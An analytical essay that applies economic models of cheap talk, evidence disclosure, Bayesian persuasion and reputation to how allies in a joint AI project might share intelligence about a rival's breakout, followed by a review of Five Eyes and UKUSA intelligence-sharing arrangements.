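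The test is stricter when breakouts are rare. The midpoint formula assumes that every degree of closeness is equally likely. Suppose instead that the likelihood falls linearly from its highest value at 0 to zero at 1. The average closeness above s is then (1 + 2s)/3, so an alarm from the sender with s = 0.3 raises expected closeness to only 0.53. That alarm would have worked under the midpoint formula but now fails, although the sender's motives and intelligence are the same. The sender would need a threshold of at least 0.4 for its alarm to work.

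### A sender that wants the check kept

In the opposite case, the receivers are inclined to accelerate. Their threshold is 0.4 and, without a report, they expect the rival to be at 0.5, so they lift the check. A sender that wants acceleration only above 0.7 reassures them whenever the rival is below that level. They then expect 0.35 and keep the check. If the sender's threshold were 0.9, they would expect 0.45 after a reassurance and lift the check anyway. Reassurance works only if half the sender's threshold is no more than the receivers' threshold (s/2 ≤ r). Like a warning, it can also harm the receivers. In 43% of the cases where the sender with the 0.7 threshold reassures them, the rival is close enough that they would have wanted to accelerate.

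The symmetry disappears if the receivers already lean towards waiting, because an alarmist has to be believed to change the decision, while a member that prefers the existing course only has to keep quiet. If the threshold is again 0.6 and one member wants acceleration only above 0.9, that member says nothing below 0.9. Its silence lowers the receivers' expectation to 0.45, and they keep the check, as they would have done anyway. They would also keep it if the member never warned anyone, because their expectation would stay at 0.5. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the member is withholding information that its partners would have wanted.

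Groves was already set on building the bomb as fast as possible, so a reassuring report, rather than a warning, needed enough credibility to change his course.

### Talk between governments that fear each other

The sender in these examples has information but no decision to make. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) examines two countries that each have some information and must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If military technology favours attack, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If it favours defence, each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. At least one country observes the balance between attack and defence with a slight error. A country can therefore be certain that defence is favoured without knowing what the other has observed, or what the other believes about the first country's observation.

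In this model both countries always defect, even when the readings clearly favour cooperation. A country with a bad enough reading is sure to defect. A country with a slightly better reading fears that the other country's reading is bad enough to make it defect, so it defects too. A country with an even better reading fears that the other is in this second position, and the same reasoning extends to countries with excellent readings.

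Letting the countries talk first makes no difference in several versions of the game. It doesn't help when only one country can speak and its list of possible messages is finite, however long. It also doesn't help when each country can send one of two messages, if cooperating with a partner that cooperates is only slightly better than defecting. This is because each country wants the other to cooperate regardless of what it plans to do itself, so a country that is about to defect sends the same friendly message as one that is about to cooperate.

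Acharya and Ramsay show that talk fails when defection is the safer choice for a country unsure of the other, but cooperation becomes possible when it is not. They contrast this result with Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 finding that talk can make cooperation more likely when countries are uncertain about each other's costs of arming. Allies in a joint AI project ought to be in a better position than two wary rivals. But if each member suspects that another might secretly resume training at home, a promise to keep the pause is a message that a cheat would send too.

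### When the partners do not know the bias

The calculations so far assume that the receivers know exactly what the sender wants, but allies rarely do. This uncertainty sometimes makes talk less informative. Suppose receivers with a threshold of 0.6 think the sender's threshold is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.1. The more extreme sender, with a threshold of 0.1, raises the alarm more often, so it accounts for more than half of all alarms. The expected closeness after an alarm is 0.594, just below the receivers' threshold, so they ignore even the moderate sender, whom they would have believed had they known its aims. If they think there is only a 40% chance that the sender is the extreme one, the expected closeness rises to 0.604. They then act on the alarm, and the extreme sender benefits from the moderate one's credibility.

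Uncertainty about the direction of the bias can make talk more informative. Suppose a sender wants the response to be either 0.3 higher or 0.3 lower than the receivers do, with equal probability. If the receivers knew which, they would learn nothing, because 0.3 is above the limit of 0.25. If they don't know, the reports "high" and "low" can both carry information. An alarmist, who wants the higher response, says "high" when closeness is above 0.2, and a soother, who wants the lower one, says it only above 0.8. Receivers can't tell which type they are hearing, so they expect closeness to be 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low". Because a soother says "high" only when closeness is very high, the chance that a warning came from a soother makes every warning stronger evidence.

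This makes it less obvious that allies should declare their interests. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) reviews studies which found that revealing a sender's bias can damage communication when the size of the bias is uncertain, and one which found that it always does when the direction is uncertain. Still, the effect of disclosure depends on what the partners would otherwise assume about the sender. In the example with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1, disclosure would help a moderate ally whose partners confuse it with an extreme one.

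### Repeated reports, other subjects and less careful partners

Allies also talk more than once. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a sender and receiver who meet repeatedly and can punish each other for bad behaviour. The receiver's best result gets worse as the bias grows, but it stays better than babbling however large the bias is. The limit of 0.25 therefore applies to a single warning between parties who won't deal with each other again, and few allies are in that position.

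Partners may also have their own intelligence, but this does not always help. Moreno de Barreda shows that giving the receiver an unbiased private reading of the facts can make the sender's reports less informative. In a wide range of cases, the reading does not make up for this loss, and both sides end up worse off. A second informed sender is more promising, because Sobel notes that full honesty can be possible when the receiver can compare two reports and neither sender's bias is too large.

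A sender that always wants more alarm can still convey information by comparing two subjects. Chakraborty and Harbaugh use the example of a news network that wants its audience to take two scandals as seriously as possible. It cannot credibly say how serious either one is, but it can credibly compare them, because playing up one means playing down the other. Similarly, a member that always wants acceleration might credibly report that the rival is further ahead in cyberattacks than in biology. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, finds a similar effect in crises between states, where costless threats convey nothing when there is one issue but can convey a good deal when there are two. In his main example, the threatened state first sees a 36% chance that the other side will fight unless it gets both issues, and raises that to 69% after hearing that both matter. The effect can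 vanish when the receiver is unsure of the sender's priorities, according to a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics cited in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023).

Allies who share the work may have less reason to exaggerate. *Cheap Talk with Strategic Substitutability* (Venkatesh, 2017) changes the model so that both sides act and more effort by one reduces the need for effort by the other. Under certain conditions, the sender then reveals everything it knows. A member that can cover a shortfall in the project's effort from its own budget has less need to frighten its partners into covering it.

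The model also assumes that receivers draw the right conclusion from every report, but busy ministers may not. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers receivers who change their minds too little after each piece of evidence. When the truth is at the top of the scale, a sender biased upwards can gain by proving the same fact twice, because the second proof raises the receivers' belief further even though it contains nothing new. The study assumes that the sender can commit to a way of revealing evidence, so it applies only loosely to plain talk. Still, partners who hear the same alarm in three successive briefings should ask whether anything has been added since the first.

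Trusting the sender completely can be the smaller mistake. If b is 0.05 and the receivers accept every number, the sender overstates by exactly 0.05, because that gives it the response it wants. The receivers' average squared error is then 0.0025, less than a sixth of what it is when they interpret the three ranges correctly. This is hard to sustain, because once the receivers know that every number is 0.05 too high, they will want to subtract 0.05. It also works only if the sender's true bias is small. If the bias were 0.4, accepting the sender's numbers could be far worse than ignoring them.

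## When do evidence, cost or reputation make a warning believable?

If a sender's bias is large enough, its partners learn nothing from its claims alone in a single exchange. It may still persuade them by showing evidence, giving up something valuable, or drawing on a record they trust. Economists have worked out when each of these makes a report believable, but secret intelligence about a rival's AI only partly meets those conditions.

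### Evidence that partners can check

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more if the customer buys more. The salesman can withhold data or describe them vaguely, but he cannot misstate them. Milgrom proves that the salesman will still disclose everything relevant to the purchase, provided the customer draws sensible conclusions from what he says and what he leaves out. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument in 1981.

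The argument uses the earlier scale of closeness from 0 to 1. Suppose the sender wants the strongest possible response. Everyone knows that it holds an image showing exactly how close the rival is, and that it can reveal or hide the image but not alter it. If the sender hid every image, its partners would go on expecting 0.5, so a sender whose image shows more than 0.5 would rather reveal it. The partners then infer from silence that the image shows less than 0.5 and expect 0.25, which leads every sender with an image above 0.25 to reveal it too. The expectation then falls to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until partners take silence to mean 0.

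If a member refuses to show its image, its partners treat the refusal as evidence against its case. This can be good news for them, since they conclude that the rival is far behind when an alarmist refuses, but they conclude that a breakout is imminent if the member refusing wants to keep the safety check.

The size of the bias hardly matters when evidence can be checked. A sender that wants a response 0.4 higher than its partners do could tell them nothing by cheap talk, but with checkable evidence it ends up revealing everything. However, the partners have to be as suspicious as Milgrom's customer, whose attitude he describes as "extreme skepticism". If they assume that an ally has good reasons for staying silent, it can hide whatever it wants.

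Milgrom also considers a customer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman presents the most favourable items, and the customer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest of these. Suppose an ally holds eight intercepts, each of which could point to any closeness from 0 to 1, and briefs its partners on three that point to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the partners took these as typical, they would put closeness at 0.8. They should instead assume the other five lie below 0.7 and average perhaps 0.35, which lowers the average of all eight to 0.52. They can make this correction only if they know how many intercepts the ally holds.

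The result depends on knowledge of that kind. Milgrom points out that the customer in his model can in effect check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but an ally's partners can seldom check such a statement.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the business. His answer was that investors do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager without any cannot prove it. Silence might therefore be innocent. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that it would thus be a mistake to suspect every silent manager, but that managers with something to hide are also harder to detect.

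Suppose the sender that wants alarm has an image only half the time. It shows the image whenever the result is higher than t, the level its partners would assume from silence. The silent senders are then those with no image, for whom the best guess is 0.5, and those whose image shows a level below t, for whom the average is t/2. Weighting the two groups by their size gives t = (0.5 + t²/2)/(1 + t), so t is about 0.41. The sender hides anything below 0.41, and its partners respond to silence as if the rival were at 0.41.

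About 29% of this sender's silences conceal evidence. In the rest, the sender has no evidence, but its partners can't tell these silences from concealment, so their estimate is slightly lower than the 0.5 they would have expected if they had known. These figures depend heavily on the chance that the sender has evidence.

| Chance that the sender has evidence | A sender that wants alarm hides anything below | A sender that wants reassurance hides anything above | Share of silences that are concealment |
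|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.59 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 90% |

The reassurance column is more worrying for a joint AI project. A member that wants to keep the safety check could withhold an image that puts the rival at 0.95. If its partners think there was only an even chance that it had an image, they put the rival at 0.59, and they keep the check if they would lift it only above 0.6. If they knew that the member had an image 90% of the time, its silence would raise their estimate to 0.76, and they would lift the check. So partners learn more from an ally's silence when they know what that ally can observe, but intelligence services usually prefer to hide this.

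Protecting sources is another innocent reason for silence. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia on senders who lose something by disclosing, and who therefore keep weaker evidence to themselves. Suppose everyone knows that the sender has an image, but showing it would endanger a source, and losing that source would hurt the sender as much as a drop of 0.3 in its partners' response. The sender then hides any image with a strength below 0.6, and its partners respond to silence as they would to an image of strength 0.3. Showing an image of strength 0.5, for example, would raise their response by only 0.2, which is less than the loss of 0.3. If losing the source were as bad as a drop of 0.5 or more, the sender would never show anything.

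*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that a cost prevents unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosure. This gives partners a rough test of an ally's excuse for withholding evidence. An ally that says a breakout is weeks away is implying that the benefit of convincing them is enormous, so it ought to be willing to risk a good deal to do so. But the test can be unfair, because the most alarming evidence may well come from the one agent inside the rival's laboratory, whose loss would hurt the ally most.

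The date of the evidence can also mislead. According to *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), a sender whose evidence is dated does best to delay disclosing bad evidence. If the evidence is undated, the sender may delay even good evidence so that it looks fresh. An ally's undated photograph of a half-built data centre could be a week or a year old, which changes what it implies about the rival's current progress.

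### Intelligence about a shared threat

*National Responses to Transnational Terrorism* (Jensen 2012), a University of Copenhagen working paper, applies the reasoning about disclosure to intelligence sharing. In its model, two countries face the same terrorist group. Each receives its own secret signal of how much damage the group can do, then decides whether to pay for defences at home. The group attacks the country that has not invested, or picks one at random if both made the same choice. When one country invests, an attack on the other therefore becomes more likely.

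Each country always prefers that the other not invest, so each would like the other to think the threat is small. If the countries can share their signals verifiably, there is an equilibrium in which both share everything. A country with a low signal shows it to reassure its neighbour, and the neighbour treats silence as a sign of the highest possible threat. If they can only make claims that the other can't verify, full sharing is impossible, because a country with a high signal would pretend to have a low one. There are also equilibria in which they share nothing.

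The model is useful here because its countries are tempted to understate the threat, whereas most discussion of biased intelligence concerns exaggeration. The countries are not enemies and face the same threat. They have an incentive to mislead each other only because one country's precautions make the other a likelier target. Members of a joint AI project might be in a similar position if a frightened partner would pull its researchers or computing power out of the project to protect itself.

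Jensen also finds that secrecy can make both countries spend too much. Suppose defences cost 10 and halve the chance that an attack succeeds. If both countries know that an attack would cause damage of 15, they can agree to do without defences. When their signals are private, each worries that the other has seen something worse and will invest, so each invests at a lower expected level of damage than if they pooled what they knew. Jensen's main exception is a threat that both countries initially thought very small, where two frightening signals seen together can trigger spending that neither would have triggered alone.

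Jensen thinks the verifiable case fits the United States and Britain, while cheap talk is closer to relations between the United States and Pakistan. Some intelligence is hard to verify even between close allies. For example, a partner learns what an informant said in an interview only through the account of the service that interviewed him. Jensen suggests that the damage a false report would do to a close ally's reputation may partly substitute for proof. His model also assumes that each country always has a signal and knows that the other has one. If a country were unsure whether its ally had a signal, the kind of doubt Dye describes, full sharing would no longer be guaranteed.

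### Choosing what to investigate

A sender that truthfully reports everything it finds can also mislead its partners by choosing what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation but decides which witnesses to question and which tests to run. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the evidence raises the probability of guilt to at least 50%. With the best choice of investigation, the prosecutor obtains convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

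Suppose an ally wants its partners to accelerate. The partners put the chance of a breakout at 10% and will accelerate if it reaches 50%. A perfect investigation would lead them to accelerate 10% of the time. The ally instead picks one that flags every breakout, but also flags one in nine cases where there is none. A search for very large data centres might work like this, if every rival close to a breakout has one and some ordinary programmes do too. Out of 100 situations, the search flags all 10 breakouts and 10 of the other 90. Half of the flags are real, so the partners accelerate after every flag, which is 20% of the time. That is twice as often as with a perfect investigation, and the ally has made no false statements.

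The partners gain nothing from this intelligence. They decide correctly in 90 of the 100 situations (the 80 without a flag and the 10 with a real breakout). They would have been right just as often if they had never accelerated.

The ally also does not want to investigate further. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who has chosen the best investigation for its purposes never wants more information afterwards, whatever the result. A second search, such as an inspection of the chips inside the data centres, would show that half of the flags are false. So when an ally presents a suspicious finding, its partners can ask which obvious follow-up it has not done.

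A sender that wants to reassure its partners can use the same method. If the partners start with a 60% chance of a breakout and will keep the safety check only if that chance falls to 50%, the sender needs an investigation that, out of 100 situations, finds nothing in the 40 without a breakout and in 40 of the 60 with one. The partners then keep the check 80% of the time. A search limited to the rival's known sites could produce this result if much of the rival's work is elsewhere.

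This kind of persuasion is limited because careful partners revise their beliefs both up and down, and those beliefs must average out to their prior. If the prior is 10%, reports can raise their belief to 50% at most 20% of the time. If they required 80% before accelerating, the ally could succeed at most 12.5% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender does at least as well in their model as in any other form of communication with the same partners, so these limits also apply to cheap talk and selective disclosure.

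The ceiling protects partners only if they know what the ally chose to investigate. Clinical researchers register a trial before it begins, so readers know what they set out to test, but intelligence services do not publish their search plans. Suppose the ally runs a looser search that flags 45 of the 90 situations without a breakout. The chance that a flagged situation is a real breakout is then 10 in 55, or 18%. Partners who still believe the search flags only one in nine of the situations without a breakout will put that chance at 50% and accelerate after every flag, which is 55% of the time.

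### Paying to be believed

A sender that cannot prove its warning may be able to make it believable by accepting a loss. In lecture notes on crises between states from *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) explains that the loss must be so large that a bluffer would not accept it even if the bluff were certain to work. In one of his examples, winning a dispute is worth 10 and the status quo is worth 0. If a determined state loses 5 by escalating and a bluffer loses 11, a bluffer that won would still end up with −1, so only the determined state escalates.

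In the joint project, suppose an honest sender with real evidence gains 10 if its partners accelerate, because it escapes a real danger. An opportunist with no evidence gains 4, perhaps in contracts for its companies. If the warning requires a payment of 5, the honest sender still gains 5, but the opportunist loses 1. Any payment between 4 and 10 separates them, and one near the lower end is better for everyone because the honest sender has to pay too. But if the opportunist also stands to gain 10, no payment that is the same for both can separate them, because the opportunist would pay as much as the honest sender.

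A payment that is too small to separate them can still help. Suppose the payment is 3, and the partners again start out believing a breakout is 10% likely and act if they come to believe it is at least 50% likely. In one equilibrium, the opportunist warns in only 10 out of every 90 situations without a breakout, and the partners accept three out of four warnings.

Half of all warnings are then real. The opportunist gains nothing by warning more often, because its average gain from a warning, three quarters of 4, equals the 3 it pays. Without the payment, it would warn every time and the partners would ignore it.

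The payments so far are sunk costs, which the sender bears whatever happens next. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished them in 1997 from tying hands, where a government makes a commitment that will hurt it later if it backs down. The equivalent for a warning is a penalty that the sender suffers if the alarm proves false. Suppose the sender agrees to give up voting rights worth 20 to it if an inquiry finds that there was no breakout. A sender whose evidence is right 90% of the time expects to lose 2. An opportunist whose alarm is false 90% of the time expects to lose 18, which is more than it could gain even if acceleration were worth 10 to it. A penalty for false alarms can therefore separate the reliable sender from the opportunist when a sunk cost cannot.

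Such a penalty works only if someone can later establish the facts, which may be hard. If the rival never announces a breakout, the sender can claim that the rival hid it or that the project's own acceleration discouraged it. Slantchev also warns that public commitments can trap a government in a position it would privately like to leave. In his account, a weak state may go to war because it has made retreat too embarrassing. An ally that has staked its reputation on an alarm might similarly keep defending it after its own analysts have changed their minds.

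A sender could plausibly sacrifice several things to make its warning believable. One is an intelligence source, which it could expose by showing material that reveals where it came from, as the United States risked doing when it declassified intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine. The material is also evidence, so it can persuade partners through its content as well as through the sacrifice. But only the sender knows what the source was worth, and it may give up one that it expected to lose anyway.

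A government can back its warning about a rival's AI progress by contributing its own computing power to a joint effort with its allies. The allies can measure that contribution relatively easily, but it is weak evidence for the warning if the government wanted to speed up AI development anyway. Similarly, Israel's military preparations did not settle whether it meant to strike Iran. The contribution would be more convincing if the government took the chips from its own companies and let its allies decide how to use them.

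I think the best way for a sender to make its warning believable is to accept inspection of the files behind it. An honest sender mainly risks revealing its sources. A sender that is bluffing has more to lose, because inspection could expose the bluff.

Lying can itself carry a penalty, for example if officials must sign their assessments and answer for them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies senders for whom each further step away from the truth adds a larger penalty than the last. A rising penalty can stop the spiral of padded figures in the earlier example, where the rival is twelve months from a milestone and the sender wants its partners to plan for nine. Suppose the sender's loss is the square of the gap between nine and the date its partners plan for, plus the square of its lie, both measured in months. If the partners always add three months, the sender's best report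 is nine. They plan for twelve, and its loss is 9 + 9 = 18. If it said eight, they would plan for eleven, but its loss would be 4 + 16 = 20. The lie stays at three months, and the partners can correct for it. The correction fails when the rival is only a month or two away, because the sender cannot report a negative number of months, so the most urgent warnings are again the hardest to tell apart.

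### Reputation and the last decision

Allies who expect to deal with each other for decades have an easier safeguard, which is to judge a warning by the sender's record. In Sobel (1985), *A Theory of Credibility*, a person whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when that person would benefit from exploiting this credibility. A good record is therefore ambiguous evidence of good intentions, because an ally with hostile aims would also tell the truth about small matters to be believed about a large one.

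If partners who discovered a lie would never trust the sender again, the sender does better to be honest when the gain from lying is smaller than the chance of discovery multiplied by the value of future trust. Suppose a lie would gain the sender 10, being trusted is worth 4 a year, and each year there is an 80% chance that there will be another year in which trust matters. Future trust is then worth 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16. If the partners have a 70% chance of discovering the lie, the expected loss is 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, which is more than the sender would gain by lying.

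If the chance of another year that matters falls to 50%, future trust is worth only 4 and the expected loss from lying is 2.8, which is less than the gain, so the sender lies. If the sender thinks this is the last decision that matters, future trust is worth nothing and the sender will lie for any gain.

A government warning its allies about a breakout is unusually likely to see this as the last decision. It may believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first state with a sufficiently powerful AI will settle the balance of power for good, so its standing with its allies ten years from now hardly matters. The officials most sincerely afraid of a breakout may therefore also be the most willing to stretch the evidence for it. The chance of discovery may also be low. If it were 50% instead of 70% in the first calculation, the expected loss would be 8, and that change alone would make the lie worthwhile.

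Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that a reputation earned earlier still makes a partner's last warning more believable, although it no longer restrains the partner who gives it. His adviser is either honest, with the same aims as the listener, or biased and always in favour of the stronger response. In the last round neither has a reputation to protect, so the honest adviser tells the truth and the biased one always raises the alarm. Suppose the chance of danger is 50% and the adviser's information is right 90% of the time. An alarm then raises the listener's estimate of that chance to 90% if the listener is certain that the adviser is honest, to 77% if the listener is 80% sure, and to 63% if the listener is 50% sure.

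Partners might try to build trust on small matters first. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study repeated cheap talk in which one side controls the stakes. In the equilibria they examine, the stakes rise over time when the potential conflict of interest is large. A new AI project could begin with reports on minor questions whose answers soon become public, such as the release date of a rival's next model. But the members cannot choose when a breakout warning arrives, and it may come before they have much of a record to judge it by.

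### Why an honest ally may hold back a true alarm

Concern for reputation can also keep an honest adviser from giving a warning. In Morris's model, the honest adviser wants the listener to believe future advice, so does not want to look biased. Because the biased adviser raises the alarm more often, every alarm makes the listener a little more suspicious, even if it turns out to be correct.

With the same figures, suppose the listener is 80% sure that the adviser is honest, and expects an honest adviser to tell the truth and a biased one always to raise the alarm. That confidence falls to 78% after an alarm that proves correct, and to 29% after one that proves false. If the adviser says there is no danger, the listener becomes certain that the adviser is honest, whatever happens afterwards, because a biased adviser would have raised the alarm. An honest adviser who sees real danger can therefore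 improve its reputation by denying it.

An honest adviser who cares enough about the future gives in to this temptation and avoids raising the alarm. The more often honest advisers do this, the more suspicious any alarm looks, and Morris shows that messages can eventually stop conveying any information. This leaves the honest adviser and the listener both worse off, even though they want exactly the same thing.

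The effect need not be large. In Morris's two-round model with these figures, an honest adviser would hide a true alarm only if the later decision mattered about 42 times as much as the present one. I therefore expect the effect to suppress early and minor warnings more than a warning of an imminent breakout. For example, an ally might not report a rival's suspicious chip purchase because it wants to be believed when it warns of something worse. Its partners would then lack the early reports that might have made the later alarm easier to believe.

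Concern for reputation also makes biased advisers exaggerate less and helps listeners learn what kind of adviser they have. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from honest advisers staying silent, depending on the figures assumed, so Morris does not conclude that listeners should ignore an adviser's record.

Concern for reputation can also discourage analysts from giving reassuring reports. Morris mentions a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. In an alliance whose members suspect one another of being too soft on China, an analyst with good evidence that a Chinese laboratory has fallen behind may have the same reason to withhold it.

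## How do the Five Eyes guard against distorted intelligence?

The Five Eyes agencies exchange a great deal of raw intelligence, so a partner can often examine the evidence behind a claim instead of relying on the reputation of the government that makes it. This safeguard works best for signals intelligence, which comes mainly from intercepted communications, and works better for the United States than for the other four members.

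### What the members exchange

Britain and the United States promised not to tell any third party about their 1946 agreement, known as UKUSA, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, did not officially acknowledge the agreement until 2006. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, announced the two agencies' release of papers covering 1940 to 1956 in *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

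Under the agreement, the two sides exchange the products of every stage of work on foreign communications, including the intercepted traffic, the study of who is sending messages to whom, the codebreaking and the translations. A partner that doubts a conclusion can therefore go back to the intercept and repeat the analysis. A former intelligence official interviewed for *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) valued sharing raw intelligence because it lets agencies "check each other's homework".

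The exchange is unrestricted apart from specific exclusions. In the negotiations of October 1945, Sir Edward Travis, who led the British codebreakers, said any reservations would be "open reservations", which both sides would know about and accept. This addresses the problem Dye described, because an ally that must declare what it is withholding cannot pretend not to know it.

The promise covered communications intelligence, and members could still choose what other intelligence to share. Byman writes that during the partition of Palestine, Britain did not circulate its Joint Intelligence Committee's papers on Palestine because of perceived "Jewish sympathies" in Washington. Those papers were finished assessments, which UKUSA probably did not oblige Britain to share.

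The members also run some listening stations together, such as Pine Gap in central Australia, and post officers to one another's agencies. Their systems have become hard to separate. In *The Shallow State*, Gioe repeats a retired British general's story about a signals base he commanded. Nobody there knew what one switch did, so they turned it off, and twenty minutes later the NSA rang to ask whether its system had failed. The other members would evidently soon notice if a partner cut off a whole stream of intercepts. But Gioe, a former CIA officer, thinks that even Five Eyes services could sharply reduce the human intelligence they share by leaving out sensitive details or watering down their assessments.

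The Five Eyes members divide the world between them, with Australia covering much of Asia and New Zealand the South Pacific. Byman quotes an Australian defence study which found that the United States relies on Australia for signals intelligence in Australia's region and "does not duplicate the effort". This saves money, but it removes a second informed sender that could expose the first one's exaggerations. If only Australia listens to a particular target, its partners can check how it has interpreted the intercepts it passes on, but they cannot easily tell whether those intercepts are typical of everything it collected.

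The five countries have also reportedly agreed not to spy on one another. That makes it easier for each to let a partner's officers into its buildings, but it rules out one way of learning what the partner really thinks.

### How protecting sources hinders checking

The UKUSA agreement contains an early form of originator control. In an appendix released by NSA, each side promises not to pass the other's communications intelligence to a collaborating Commonwealth country without the other's consent, apart from any exceptions they might agree on. This is because every additional reader could leak the intelligence, and the state that intercepted the message knows best what it would lose if the target changed its codes.

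The rule also limits who can offer a second opinion. If British analysts doubted an American intercept about Asia, they would generally have needed American permission to show it to Australians who knew the region better. A November 1945 draft, also published by NSA, restricted direct contact as well. Under the draft, the American board in charge of communications intelligence could make arrangements with British Empire agencies only through its counterpart in London or with London's approval. The draft placed the same restriction on London's dealings with American agencies.

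American classification markings are another obstacle. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars foreign readers, including allies, from a document. Byman explains that the agency where the information originated must approve its release, and that officials have strong reasons to refuse. They risk punishment if they share something improperly but risk nothing if they classify too much. Busy analysts therefore tend to choose NOFORN by default. One foreign intelligence official told Byman that information from his own service was later marked NOFORN.

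An agency can instead prepare a "tearline", a version of the report with the sensitive parts removed. Byman writes that preparing one often takes a long time and that the tearline gives the ally only part of the picture. Gioe adds that the more a service removes to protect a source, the harder the report is to vet, until the recipient can hardly have high confidence in it.

The earlier scenario, in which a warning raised the chance of a breakout from 10% to 50%, shows roughly how much a partner loses by receiving only the tearline. In that scenario, the sender also warned in 10% of the cases without a breakout. Suppose a partner with the raw intercepts would recognise four out of five of these false warnings and never reject a true one. Only 2% of the cases without a breakout would then produce a warning that survived the check, and a surviving warning would raise the chance of a breakout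 to 83%. A partner with only the tearline would still put the chance at 50%.

A tearline also makes honest and dishonest omissions look alike. The recipient sees the same gap whether the ally removed a paragraph that would identify its agent or one admitting that the agent has been wrong before.

### Walsh's case for hierarchy

Secrecy also weakens the usual ways of enforcing an agreement between states. Walsh points out that a government that wants to damage a cheating partner's reputation must reveal something about the intelligence the two shared or were supposed to share. Intelligence agencies rarely reveal their sources in full even to other agencies of their own government, so a foreign partner has little chance of auditing them.

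Walsh argues that states sometimes solve this problem by accepting a hierarchy. The dominant state interprets the agreement, inspects the subordinate service's work and may punish cheating without facing retaliation. In return, the subordinate state receives money, protection or intelligence that it could not collect itself. He expects this arrangement when both sides gain a lot from sharing, cheating would do serious harm and supervision is affordable.

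An example with invented numbers shows why the dominant state would not supervise every partner. Suppose a partner's intelligence is worth 10 units, a betrayal would do 40 units of damage, and the chance of betrayal is 30%. The expected loss is 12, so sharing isn't worthwhile. If supervision uses 3 units of resources and cuts the chance of betrayal to 5%, the expected loss falls to 2 and sharing yields a net gain of 5. If a more trustworthy partner has a 5% chance of betrayal without supervision, sharing yields 8. Supervising that partner would use 3 units to prevent an expected loss of at most 2.

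Walsh tests the argument on American relations with West Germany and Britain in the early Cold War. West Germany's intelligence service grew out of a group led by Reinhard Gehlen, who had run the German army's intelligence on the eastern front. The group worked under the US Army and then the CIA, and left American control only after West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

| | West Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
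| American worries | Staff open to blackmail over their Nazi past, Soviet agents, and a government that might accept neutrality in return for reunification | Few, since the two countries' aims were similar and Soviet spies had penetrated both |
| American presence | CIA officers attached to every department of Gehlen's organisation | Many American staff at stations in Britain and British territories |
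| Access | All of the organisation's reports and the names of its staff | Most raw signals intelligence |
| Choice of targets | The CIA set requirements and approved some operations case by case | The two countries divided the world between them |
| Money | The United States paid for much of the work | The United States paid the larger share of joint technical collection |

The German arrangement was intrusive, but in return Gehlen's organisation received money and listening posts, and the Americans eventually stopped insisting on thorough checks for former war criminals. The Americans could have collected the intelligence themselves but judged that local expertise was worth the risk.

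The comparison supports Walsh's claim that supervision increases with distrust. It is weaker evidence on whether supervision makes reports more accurate. Most of the controls he describes dealt with disloyal staff, misspent money and unwanted operations, and he does not show that they caught Gehlen's organisation exaggerating Soviet strength. A CIA officer in the next office would make it harder to invent an agent but might not notice a biased judgement, especially if he shared the bias.

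### Is it really a hierarchy?

Walsh published this account in 2007, when the UKUSA agreement was still classified, so he had to infer its contents partly from a wartime agreement. The papers released since confirm his emphasis on security rules, but the restrictions on passing on intelligence and on direct contact apply equally to both sides. A formally equal agreement can be unequal in practice if one side pays most of the costs, but the text gives limited support to the idea that Britain accepted American authority.

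In his later book, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, Walsh seems to put less weight on hierarchy in the British case. He tests four hypotheses and finds mixed support for them, according to Webb (2010), in a review of the same title in the CIA's journal. Webb considers Cold War sharing between Britain and the United States the book's best example of two states whose interests were close enough that they needed little formal structure. Webb also doubts that the richer state always dominates. If only a few partners can supply something that Washington badly needs, Washington may be the weaker party despite its resources.

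*Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation* (Bock, 2012) tests the argument on British relations with the Soviet Union and the United States during the Second World War. It compares how often officers met, how detailed their exchanges were, and how firmly each pair had committed itself to sharing. The British mission in Moscow faced difficulties that ought to encourage a hierarchy, including interpreters, Soviet minders and meetings restricted to topics agreed in advance. Britain also supplied the Soviet Union with military equipment. But no hierarchy developed, and the exchanges became less frequent and less detailed. In Washington, where cooperation was easier, the partners bound themselves much more closely, yet the Americans never tried to take direct control of British intelligence.

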